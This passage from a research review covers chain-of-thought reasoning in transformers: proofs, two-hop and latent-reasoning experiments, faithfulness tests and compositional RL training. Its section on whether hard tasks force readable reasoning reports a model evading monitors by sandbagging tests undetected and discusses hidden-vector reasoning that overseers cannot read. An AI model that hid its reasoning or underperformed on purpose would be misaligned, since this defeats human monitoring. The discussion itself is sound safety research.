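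The proofs use the same construction for recombination and search, because a Turing machine can run either kind of procedure. Tracking cups is pure recombination, while depth-first route-finding is a search that tries branches and backs out of them. An exhaustive search of a Countdown puzzle has about 2.8 million paths with six numbers, and the count eventually exceeds any polynomial as more numbers are added. A chain of polynomial length can therefore solve such puzzles at every size only if some method exists that skips most of the paths.

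Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer for their proof that writes one Turing machine step per token and looks up the last visit to each tape cell. A model trained on human text might solve the same problem with larger steps, memorised fragments or a rule of thumb that fails on rare inputs, and the theorem would still hold.

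## Proofs about when step-by-step composition can be learned

Gradient descent starts from random weights, or from those of an earlier model, and repeatedly changes them a little in whatever direction reduces the error on some examples. It can miss the ideal weights that the proofs in the previous section describe if no series of small improvements leads to them. Reaching them may also take very many examples.

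### Parity with and without a running total

Parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) shows how this can happen. The parity of 20 random bits depends on all of them, so someone who knows only 19 still has to guess. Each step of a running parity needs only two bits, the parity so far and the next bit. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1.

In a version called sparse parity, only some of the bits affect the answer, and the learner isn't told which. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 bits out of 40. A model that has found 19 of the right 20 does no better than chance, so its error doesn't show that it is close. The examples do contain enough information, because each one is an equation about which bits matter, and a program that solves 50 or so of these equations together will almost always find the right set. But gradient descent doesn't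 solve equations this way, and it needs a partly correct set of bits to reduce the error before it can make progress.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) shows that a transformer can learn parity when it is trained on written steps. The steps combine the relevant bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, up to the final answer, and the model is given the correct value at every stage. If +1 and −1 stand for the two bit values, parity becomes multiplication, and an intermediate label times its two inputs always equals 1. Over 10,000 examples, these products add up to 10,000 for the right pair of inputs. For a wrong pair they mostly cancel, leaving a total within a few hundred of zero. The first gradient reflects this difference, and Kim and Suzuki prove that one update brings the error close to zero, given somewhat more than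 $d^2$ examples of $d$ bits each.

In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to measure this effect. Without intermediate steps, the models could not learn parities of four or more bits within the budget of training examples. When the models used steps on 100-bit inputs, the number of examples they needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of relevant bits.

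Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, studied parity over all $T$ bits of the input. Their upper bound on the error has $T$ as a multiplying factor if the model writes a running parity, and $T$ in the exponent if it answers in one pass. They describe this as linear versus exponential growth, although the exponent in both bounds has some further dependence on length. A large upper bound doesn't prove that the error is large, so the comparison explains the advantage of steps but doesn't prove that one-pass training must fail.

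The bound also applies to an idealised learner that finds small, "flat" weights, meaning that slight changes to them barely affect the error. Lintilhac and Shaikh tested this assumption on small networks. The trained weights were about a hundred times smaller and flatter than those in their construction. But the hardest functions their networks could learn combined only five bits at a time.

### Globality

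Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, proposed a measure of this difficulty that applies to any task. Its globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that a learner must examine together to get any useful information about the answer. Formally, it is the size of the smallest set of positions $S$ for which

$$I(X[S], \hat{P}_X; Y) \geq n^{-c}$$

for some constant $c$. The left side measures how much the tokens at those positions, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the input, reveal about the answer $Y$.

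A sparse parity of 20 bits out of 40 has a globality of 20, and writing the running parity reduces it to 2. The difficulty of parity over the entire input needs an explanation other than globality, such as Lintilhac and Shaikh's, because the count of ones already determines the answer.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing on a task exactly when the task's globality stays constant as the input grows. They prove only that learning fails when globality grows, and only for one kind of task. In this task, the input lists the arrows of a graph that forms either one large loop or three smaller ones, and the model must decide whether three marked points lie on the same loop. Under technical conditions on the model and its training, gradient descent from random weights fails to beat guessing within any polynomial amount of training.

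Their experiments used a simpler version, with either one loop of $2n$ points or two loops of $n$ points each. Any $n-1$ arrows look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least $n$. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for $n \geq 7$ in 100,000 updates, each on 512 new examples. When the training data showed the path from one marked point, one arrow at a time, models learned the task easily.

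The negative proof still holds if the model can write intermediate tokens but training doesn't show it what to write.

### How many worked examples a long chain needs

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that if training examples show every step, the number needed for a given accuracy has a limit that doesn't depend on the chain's length $T$, even though a longer chain offers more chances to make a mistake. The proof assumes that the set of possible next-token rules has finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. If the examples show only final answers, the number needed can stay constant, grow in proportion to $T$, or grow at practically any rate in between, depending on the set of rules.

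Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, found a simple method that needs as few examples as possible. For binary tokens and VC dimension $d$, it needs on the order of

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples to get whole chains right except for a fraction $\varepsilon$, with probability $1 - \delta$. The method trains several models on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote on each token. Sixteen models are enough for a chain of 1,000 tokens at 95% confidence. Different models may go wrong at different steps, but at every step most of them are right. A single model that fits all the training chains can need more examples as $T$ grows, in proportion to $\log T$.

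These theorems assume that some rule in the set is always correct and that the learner can find a rule that fits all the examples. The second assumption is hard to meet for sparse parity, because gradient descent struggles to find the rule even though about 50 examples of 40 bits each are enough to determine it without intermediate steps.

### Chains longer than those in training

Even a model that has learned each step may fail when it has to take more of them. Abbe and colleagues trained a model to follow paths of 6 arrows in loops, then tested it on paths of 12 arrows in networks of the same size. It failed, despite perfect accuracy on the training distribution. They fixed this with an "inductive scratchpad", which lets the model see only the question and its latest step. With it, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits solved parities of 50 to 55 bits, and models trained on 10-digit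 addition could add 18-digit numbers.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent can produce this ability without hiding the earlier steps. Their task is state tracking, like following the cups in the previous section. The prompt lists instructions of the form $x_3 = g_3(x_2)$, where each $g$ is an action, and the model writes the variables' values one after another. To write the next value, it must find the current value and the relevant instruction in the text, then apply the action.

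The proof uses a one-layer transformer and trains its parts separately, with correct values as labels. One-step problems contain no irrelevant instructions, so the feed-forward part can learn to apply actions. Two-step problems then train attention to pick out the right instruction. The researchers also remove position encodings and fix most of the attention weights at zero, so the model has to find instructions by matching variable names.

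How far the skill extends depends on the actions. Suppose each action turns a dial by a fixed number of places, so that only one action leads from a given position to another. After training on problems of one and two steps, the model provably solves problems up to length $d^{c}$, where $d$ is the vocabulary size and $c$ is some constant between 0 and 1. It learns to put almost all of its attention on the two relevant places in the text, so adding irrelevant instructions does little harm until there are about $d^{c}$ of them. In an experiment with a six-position dial, a model trained on five-step problems was almost perfect on 160-step problems.

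Following one of five cups through arbitrary rearrangements is harder. 24 of the 120 rearrangements move a cup from place 2 to place 4, for example, so an irrelevant instruction often gives the right next value. Training can then succeed without focusing attention as sharply. This can't fully explain the difference, since one random instruction in six is also right on the six-position dial. The weights the model learns for rearrangements are also less balanced. The proof guarantees only that the model can handle problems about twice as long as those it trained on.

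The model can still progress by doubling. It solves problems of twice the length, trains on its own solutions, and doubles again. In the experiment, it went from 5 steps to 10, 20 and 40, and the final model matched the dial model's performance up to 160 steps. Only the first round used correct labels from outside. Gradient descent therefore provably learns a task, the cup problem, that requires written steps if TC0 ≠ NC1.

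### Learning to write steps from final answers alone

In all these positive results, someone supplies correct steps at least once, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards no one does. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analysed that case using a task about two chains of $n$ points joined by arrows. The prompt lists the arrows in arbitrary order and names a starting point. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it gets a reward only if that chain contains the starting point.

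A model can solve the task directly by following the arrows forward. It can also go back and forth along the right chain, reach the end after an arbitrarily long trace, and still get the full reward, because the reward doesn't favour shorter traces.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training finds the direct route anyway if a large enough share $c$ of the examples are easy, meaning that they start within some fixed distance of the end. After a training time of order $n^2/(c\varepsilon^2)$, every step is a correct forward step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever the starting point. The proof assumes that the untrained model already moves forward somewhat more often than backward, which represents what a base model has learned before reinforcement learning.

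If every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain, such as a tenth, away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes even when training time grows exponentially with $n$. An early model sometimes jumps to the other chain or to a distant point, and after such a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. For example, if the model has a 10% chance of jumping at each step and never steps backward, then starting two steps from the end it avoids jumping 81% of the time and gets the reward in about 90% of attempts. Starting 50 steps away, it avoids jumping only 0.5% of the time and gets the reward in 50.3% of attempts. The reward is then almost a coin flip, so it carries very little information about which steps were good. Examples that start near the end do provide this information, and because the model treats all points alike, what it learns there applies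 everywhere.

This is compatible with Abbe and colleagues' finding that unsupervised steps don't help, because that finding is for a model that starts from random weights and trains only on problems with high globality. Ran-Milo and colleagues' model starts with a slight preference for the right move, and its easiest problems can be solved using a single arrow.

They also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, using systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. The rewards depended on the final answer and its format:

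| Training problems | Accuracy on problems of complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| Complexity 15 only | 52.9% |
| Even mix of 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Even mix of 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on the easier mix had never seen a problem as hard as those in the test. Training only on hard problems did much worse, though 52.9% is far from the complete lack of progress that the theorem predicts for very long chains. The theorem also allows all the examples to be easy, but in the experiments, models trained only on very easy problems didn't generalise to hard ones.

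On problems where the relevant variables formed a single chain, 98 of 100 correct solutions first traced the dependencies back from the target, then calculated the values in order. In this setting, training on outcomes favours a policy that goes straight to the answer. But each point on a chain has only one forward arrow, so a model that follows the arrows never faces the choice between promising routes that Countdown requires.

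### Familiar skills in unfamiliar combinations

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, explain that training on steps helps the model combine skills it has learned separately. Their test questions chain two facts. For example, one fact might give a person's birthplace and the other that town's mayor, and the model must name the mayor of the person's birthplace. The town is the bridge between the facts.

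Their theory splits the error into a part for familiar combinations and a part for unfamiliar ones:

$$\text{error}^2 \leq \frac{2R^2}{N}\left[(1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{familiar}} + \alpha\,D_{\text{unfamiliar}}\right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\alpha$ is the share of test questions with unfamiliar combinations, and $R$ describes how much the loss varies. Each $D$ measures how far that kind of question departs from the training data. $D$ is zero for familiar combinations. When the model writes the bridge for an unfamiliar combination, $D$ splits into two smaller parts, one for finding the bridge from the question and one for finding the answer once the bridge is known. Both parts can be small if training covered each fact separately and the model ignores the rest of the question.

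Without steps, $D_{\text{unfamiliar}}$ is infinite if a combination never occurs in training, so the bound doesn't limit the error, but it doesn't prove that there will be any either. The evidence that models fail comes from an experiment in which Yao and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about 2,000 invented entities and 200 relations. They included 5% of the facts only singly, never as part of a two-fact question. Without steps, the model eventually learned familiar combinations but never answered questions that combined these facts, even after millions of updates. With steps, it mastered familiar combinations in about 4,000 updates and also did well on the unfamiliar ones.

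The team then checked which word each layer's vectors would predict, and replaced vectors to see whether the output changed. They found that in the first forward pass, the model finds the bridge at layer 3 for familiar combinations and layer 5 for unfamiliar ones, then writes it. In the next pass, it uses the written bridge and the second relation to find the answer, ignoring the original entity and first relation. The theory depends on this, because it makes the second lookup work like a single fact. Yao and colleagues suggest that finding the bridge early leaves more layers for the second lookup. That seems less important when the model writes the bridge, because the second lookup then gets a whole new pass.

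The steps in the training data don't all have to be correct. When fewer than 20% of the examples had a wrong second step, the model was largely unaffected. Errors in both steps did much more damage.

For longer chains, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, bounded the error of a model that has trained on single steps and never seen a complete chain:

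$$R_{\text{chain}} \leq \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i.$$

Here $R_i$ is the average loss on step $i$, $k$ is the number of tokens per step, and $B$ is the largest possible loss on one token. The multiplier doesn't depend on the chain's length, but it is always above $2k$, so it is above 20 when each step has ten tokens. The sum grows as the chain gets longer, unless each step becomes more accurate.

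The part of the error that comes from limited data grows more slowly because the same model learns from all the steps. It is proportional to $\sqrt{T/n}$ for a chain of $T$ steps and $n$ examples of each step, so quadrupling the chain length doubles it. Hanneke and colleagues' result has no such growth because they assume that a perfect rule exists and that the training data contains complete chains.

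Liang and colleagues construct a task in which every mistake reaches the final answer, so in general the sum can't be avoided. The bound doesn't account for going back to correct mistakes. Each mismatch between single steps in training and those in the full problem also adds to the bound. In their experiments, keeping track of the current state in the written text was crucial.

### From these proofs to large models

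The proofs about training use much simpler models than those in practical use, and most supply steps that a real training set may lack:

| Result | Model | Source of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lintilhac and Shaikh | Two attention layers, with an idealised learner | Correct labels |
| Huang and colleagues | One layer, trained in separate stages | Correct labels on short problems, then the model's own solutions |
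| Ran-Milo and colleagues | One layer with simplified attention, partly fixed | The model's own attempts |

Real training text often skips steps or gets them wrong, and most of it has no labels for the intermediate values. These proofs also leave out prior learning, which may help large models. A model that has already learned to count from other text doesn't have to discover parity from random weights, so a proof that training from scratch fails may not apply to it.

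Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the "simpler learned skills" are also much harder to identify in real problems than in synthetic tasks, where the researcher decides what counts as one step. The composition bounds depend on the individual steps being familiar, and nobody can check that without knowing what the skills are.

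## Experiments that compare answers with and without written steps

Experimenters can test large pretrained models by asking the same questions twice, once letting the model write out its steps and once making it answer immediately. The difference between the two scores measures how much the written steps help, provided the model hasn't memorised the answers.

### Two-hop questions about invented facts

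Two-hop questions, like those in Yao and colleagues' experiment, link two facts through a shared entity called the bridge. In "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", the bridge is John Lennon. But a model that immediately answers "Yoko Ono" may have learned the answer from training text that mentions Ono and the song together, without ever looking up Lennon. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled this out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by using made-up facts.

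The researchers invented 693 chains such as Russ, Hay and Showing, in which Russ's spouse is Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on both facts in every chain. The two facts were always in separate documents, and each came in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the fact rather than a particular sentence. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question (in this example, where Russ's spouse was born), answered both with and without the bridge (Hay), so the models saw many examples of the skill they would need. The test used two-hop questions about the other 243 chains.

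All four models recalled the single facts perfectly, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote the bridge first. When they had to name the city immediately, they did no better than chance. Partial progress might not show up in accuracy, so the researchers also checked how much probability Llama and Qwen gave to the right city. Both models gave it about the same probability as a city that was the answer to a different question.

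The order of the layers doesn't seem to explain this. A model that finds Hay in layer 20 can't use a fact about Hay stored in layer 10 during the same pass. But if training spread the facts evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be near 50%. The researchers also tested this explanation by training the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into the layers above them, which didn't help. They also trained the model to represent the bridge at layer 10, and it learned to do so for the training chains but not for new ones.

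Llama did combine facts without written steps in some conditions. It answered some two-hop questions correctly when both facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other chains. It also answered some correctly when both facts had been in the same training document, but that is weak evidence of composition, because a model trained on Russ and Showing together can associate them directly, without using Hay.

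The most convincing case combined invented facts with real ones. For example, the researchers taught Llama that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked for that language's release year. No training text connects Nadia with the year, so the model has to link them through Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps. It therefore combined the two facts successfully in roughly a third of the cases where it knew both.

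Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model has to use the bridge as both an output and an input. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay as an output, and training on "Hay's birthplace is Showing" teaches it to use Hay as an input. The internal vector that makes the model say "Hay" may not work as the start of another lookup. Writing the word solves this because the model then reads "Hay" as ordinary input on its next pass. The hypothesis doesn't explain why one real fact is enough to make the chain work, and the researchers didn't resolve that question.

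### Newer models without written steps

A model the size of Llama 3 8B can still fail at two hops if it has had less training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, in which the prompt contained all the facts. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three more each said that another person had the same birth year as one of them, and the seventh asked for a birth year that could be found by following one of these links. Guessing among the three years would be correct 33.3% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared after 500 tokens of background text.

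The strongest models do much better than this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks without written reasoning. On chained lookups, GPT-5.5 scored 63%, while Astra scored 100%, including on chains of ten. On a causal reasoning benchmark, the scores were 44% and 100%. Scores on puzzles that people usually solve with some trial and error rose by different amounts, from 34% to 78% on chess puzzles but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku.

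In the same analysis, Astra's estimated time horizon without written steps is 15 to 40 minutes, meaning that it completes about half of the tasks that take people that long. GPT-5.5's was 3 minutes. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 was that models would reach 7 minutes around 2028. Astra's estimate is uncertain because it got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks, so the raw accuracies are better evidence of the change. The raw fit gave 2.5 hours, which the analysts reduced to about 19 minutes by adding ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks on which they assumed Astra would score zero.

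Subramani wrote 24 new prompts, mostly multi-hop questions, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. One group of prompts asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to a certain city's airport, and each version described the city less directly:

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
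|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. These figures are rough because they come from a few prompts, all written by one person. A limit on serial depth would produce the drop down the table, but each extra link also gives the model another chance to get a fact wrong, and the table isn't enough to separate the two causes.

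It isn't clear why Astra is so much better. It reportedly runs part of its network in loops, though Raschka treats the details of the architecture as rumour. Subramani thinks loops may help by letting the model use its early layers again to retrieve facts after it has found the bridge. That fits the layer-order explanation, which did poorly in Balesni and colleagues' experiment on Llama. Subramani says OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra simply being more intelligent, which doesn't identify a mechanism.

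### Gains from writing on standard benchmarks

Two-hop questions are artificial, so Tughanbulut Kurtulush made the same comparison on five common benchmarks in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*. GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps, and MATH has harder mathematics. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, ARC-Challenge has science questions, and HumanEval has tasks that require writing short Python functions. When answering directly, models could write up to 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, compared with 2,048 when using chain of thought.

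| Accuracy, direct → with written steps | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23% → 91% | 14% → 74% | 40% → 94% |
| MATH | 17% → 84% | 5% → 63% | 32% → 87% |
| MMLU | 74% → 79% | 69% → 71% | 82% → 84% |
| ARC-Challenge | 91% → 91% | 82% → 86% | 95% → 95% |
| HumanEval | 74% → 46% | 52% → 61% | 62% → 85% |

Writing out steps produces large gains in mathematics, and memorised answers don't explain them. When Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the GSM8K problems, the gap between scores with and without written steps stayed at 60 to 65 points.

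Direct answers became less accurate as problems within a benchmark needed more steps. When answering directly, the larger Qwen model got 45.5% of the MATH problems with one equation right and 15.4% of those with seven or more. With written steps, it scored 88.3% and 82.7%. On GSM8K, its direct score fell from 54.2% on one-step problems to 18.0% on problems with four to six steps. It got only one of the 14 longest problems right (7.1%). Accuracy with written steps fell little, which suggests that the drop in direct accuracy isn't just due to longer problems being harder in other ways.

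HumanEval is the only benchmark where writing out reasoning clearly lowered the score, and only for the smaller Qwen model. This comparison doesn't isolate written reasoning, since a model that writes a function directly is already writing its steps as code. The figures are also questionable, because the small Qwen model beat the large one by 12 points without written reasoning, and the large model's direct scores by depth (28.6%, 17.7% and 0%) can't average to the 62% in the overall results.

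Kurtulush had derived his predictions from Chen, Peng and Wu's bound, which depends on $Hdp$. The bound itself makes no prediction at these sizes. It guarantees failure only when the prompt is at least

$$n^* = (Hdp)^{2^{4L}}$$

tokens long, where $L$ is the number of layers. For the small Qwen model, which has the lowest threshold of the three, $n^*$ is a number with more than $10^{34}$ digits. $Hdp$ also ranks the models wrongly. Llama's is 65,536 and the small Qwen model's is 57,344, yet Llama did worse on direct GSM8K answers.

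The results gave more support to the looser idea that writing helps with serial work. Across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between a task's assigned depth and its gain from writing was 0.66. But the analysis used only two depth levels, one for mathematics and code and the other for the multiple-choice tests, so the correlation shows little more than that the first group gained more. Before finishing the data collection, Kurtulush had also predicted that extra steps would hurt performance on shallow tasks, but on MMLU and ARC-Challenge the effect ranged from zero to 4.6 points in favour of writing. Since the models may have seen those questions in training, this isn't a clean test of shallow computation.

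The study also can't distinguish the benefit of reading back an intermediate result from the benefit of extra computation, because the models got both at once.

### Filler tokens

Replacing the written steps with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, helps separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of what the steps say. Filler tokens give the model more positions to compute in parallel but add almost no serial depth, because the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out, so it can't read intermediate results from them.

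Dots didn't help the models that Wei and colleagues prompted. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau and colleagues later trained models to use them, but Balesni and colleagues note that this training works only with a particular mix of examples, some with written steps and some without.

Astra seems to use filler without special training for the test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* added a list of counting numbers to each question. With 500 numbers, accuracy on competition mathematics rose 12 points from 77%, and 1,000 numbers gave no larger gain. Gains on a hashing task were under 5 points. On a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, ten numbers lowered the score by 14 points. The chained lookups would have shown most directly whether filler helps with serial work, but they had no room for improvement.

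Written steps could therefore help a model like Astra partly by adding parallel computation. Filler can't explain the two-hop results with invented facts, because the models already had plenty of computation for each lookup and needed the name of the bridge entity.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some experimental models produce intermediate results without writing them out in words. The methods Coconut and CODI feed the vector from the model's top layer back in as the next input without turning it into a token, so no one can read the steps directly. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) used both methods to fine-tune the small models GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, each with six hidden steps.

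On arithmetic word problems, the Llama model scored 30% when trained to answer directly, 36% with Coconut, 56% with CODI and 59% with written steps. Replacing the hidden vectors with averages of vectors from other problems lowered accuracy by 6 to 32 points, depending on the model and method, so the vectors carry information about the problem.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that removing the hidden steps almost never changed the answer on two sets of logic puzzles. These puzzles give a list of statements such as "every yerpus is a yimpus" and ask which category someone belongs to. Earlier researchers had proposed that a hidden vector can hold several branches of such a puzzle at once, which would let the model search them in parallel. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's result is evidence against this for fine-tuned models. They cite a concurrent study by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues that found parallel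 search in models trained from scratch but not in fine-tuned ones.

They then tried to read the hidden steps the models used for arithmetic. They listed the ten tokens each vector most resembled, and looked for a complete correct solution spread over the steps in a workable order. When a model had answered correctly, they found such a solution 65% to 93% of the time, allowing it to also use numbers from the question. Solutions to other problems turned up at most 8% of the time. This suggests that the hidden reasoning mostly follows the same steps as written arithmetic.

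The steps became harder to recover as problems got longer. For GPT-2 with Coconut, the share of correct answers with a readable solution fell from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step ones. With CODI, it fell from 85% to 20%. Longer solutions have more steps to recover, but that explains only part of the drop. If each step were as likely to be readable as in the two-step problems, the five-step figures would be about 98% for Coconut and 67% for CODI.

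The models may be merging steps. In one example, a model skipped the sum 36 + 40 and added 36, 46 and 40 together at the end. The method counted this as a failure because that solution wasn't on its list. The GPT-2 Coconut training allowed two vectors for each of three steps, so longer solutions had to fit into the same six vectors. The method also can't recognise numbers that take several tokens. The falling figures therefore show that this way of reading the vectors gets worse as solutions get longer, but how much of the reasoning is unreadable in principle remains an open question.

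Hidden steps can also handle two-hop questions. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a method that matched written steps fairly closely on these questions, including when the model had learned the facts in fine-tuning. So the failure that Balesni and colleagues found applies to ordinary transformers with ordinary training, not to unwritten reasoning in general.

### Whether the text is decoration

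If models can do so much internally, the written steps may be only an account produced alongside the real computation. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) takes this position and treats the text as only a partial view of what happens in the hidden states.

The experiment with invented facts is the clearest counterexample. The models had learned both facts but scored at chance until they wrote the name of the bridge entity, so writing it must have helped them answer. Yao and colleagues' small model, discussed in the previous section, did not even use the original entity once the bridge was written. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found similar evidence by removing steps from the end of written solutions. On arithmetic, GPT-2 needed an average of 98% of its steps, and Llama 89%, to reach the answer it gave with all of them.

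On one of the logic datasets, though, both models settled on their final answer after about half of the text, and the rest did not change it. On the other logic dataset, models trained to answer both ways scored 1 to 7 points lower with written steps than with direct answers.

Researchers have also corrupted the steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning and let it continue. The model relied heavily on the altered text on some tasks and mostly ignored it on others. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), Boshi Wang and colleagues put invalid reasoning into the worked examples in a prompt, and the models kept more than 80% of their usual performance. But the models still wrote coherent steps of their own, so this result mainly shows that models use the examples to learn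 what kind of text to produce.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group, is harder to reconcile with the idea that the content of the steps matters. The group trained transformers to solve path-finding problems by first writing out the log of a search algorithm. Even models trained only on correct logs sometimes wrote an invalid log and then a correct path. When the group trained models on logs unrelated to the problem, accuracy stayed about the same and sometimes improved. The logs those models wrote can't have been passing along intermediate results in the way their words suggest.

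These findings are compatible if models use their written steps only when they need them. When a model can't work out a fact in one pass, it has to use the text to reach it, and an error there will usually make the answer wrong. When it can already find the answer internally, it can write almost anything first and still get the answer right. A backtracking step in a trace therefore doesn't by itself prove that the model searched rather than recombined learned skills. To test this, researchers have to delete or alter the step and see whether the answer changes.

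### Whether hard tasks force readable reasoning

Some safety researchers infer that a sufficiently hard task will force a model to reason in text that people can check. Balesni and colleagues give a version of this argument, in which models that couldn't combine two facts without writing would also need to write for many complex tasks. Their own positive results, and Astra's, rule out that simple version. A weaker version can still hold because every fixed network has some limit on serial depth, but it requires four conditions. The task must require more dependent steps than the model can do in one pass, and that limit is rising. Text must also be the only way to pass results from one step to the next. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* warns that a switch to hidden vectors could erase the difference between written and unwritten performance at once, and Sheffield and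 colleagues want companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. The text must also mean what it appears to mean. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no sign of reasoning concealed in unrelated text, but also that Astra controls what it writes better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. Finally, the specific thought that a monitor is looking for must be long. A model may need thousands of tokens to write a program but only one or two steps to decide to write it badly. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and the company thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

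## Experiments that teach skills separately and then train their combination

Balesni and colleagues taught their models invented facts, but also trained them on 450 chains with worked two-hop answers. A harder test is whether a model that knows each skill and can write at length will start chaining them without such examples. Several teams have studied this by inventing skills, teaching them one at a time, and then using reinforcement learning on problems that combine them.

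### Invented string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_2 removes vowels, and func_16 shortens any run of a repeated letter to one letter. To work out func_16(func_2("noon")), a model has to apply the inner function first, which gives "nn", and then the outer one, which gives "n". In the opposite order, "noon" becomes "non" and then "nn".

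In the first of two training stages, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read the code of one function and predicted its output, writing out its reasoning. The team kept the correct responses, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to learn to connect a name such as func_16 with what the function does. In the second stage, the model never saw the code. It made 16 attempts at each problem, and reinforcement learning rewarded the attempts that ended with the right string. The team trained one version on single functions, one on pairs, and one on an even mix of the two. The test problems used functions left out of the second stage, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering a pair from training.

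Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on chains of three to six. Training on pairs produced 64% accuracy on new pairs. It also improved accuracy on chains longer than any in training, from about 5% to around 30% on three functions and from 1% to 15% on four. *OMEGA* (2025) describes a similar failure in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both.

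The base model, which had completed only the first stage, knew the functions and could write up to 8,192 tokens, but it didn't chain the functions. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the answers to three-function problems. In more than half of its failures, the base model ignored the composition, often working out one function and stopping, and in more than a third it misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model never ignored the composition in its answers, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

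These slips are more common than expected from the single-function scores. If the model got each function right 90% of the time, it would get about 73% of three-function problems right, but it got less than a third. This may be partly because several of the functions double or repeat their input, so the intermediate strings can be longer than the 3 to 10 characters on which the model learned each function.

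The sample responses also show how hard it is to classify a trace by its appearance. One problem was to remove the vowels from "htoek", double each remaining letter, and alternate the case. The base model only alternated the case and answered hToEk. The model trained on pairs eventually gave the right answer, hHtTkK. It first removed the vowels, but then doubled the letters of the original string by mistake and got hHtToOeEkK. It went back, used "htk" instead, and repeated the same calculation several times before answering. The mistake came from misreading the nesting, and the problem has only one correct sequence of steps, but someone counting reversals might call this trace search.

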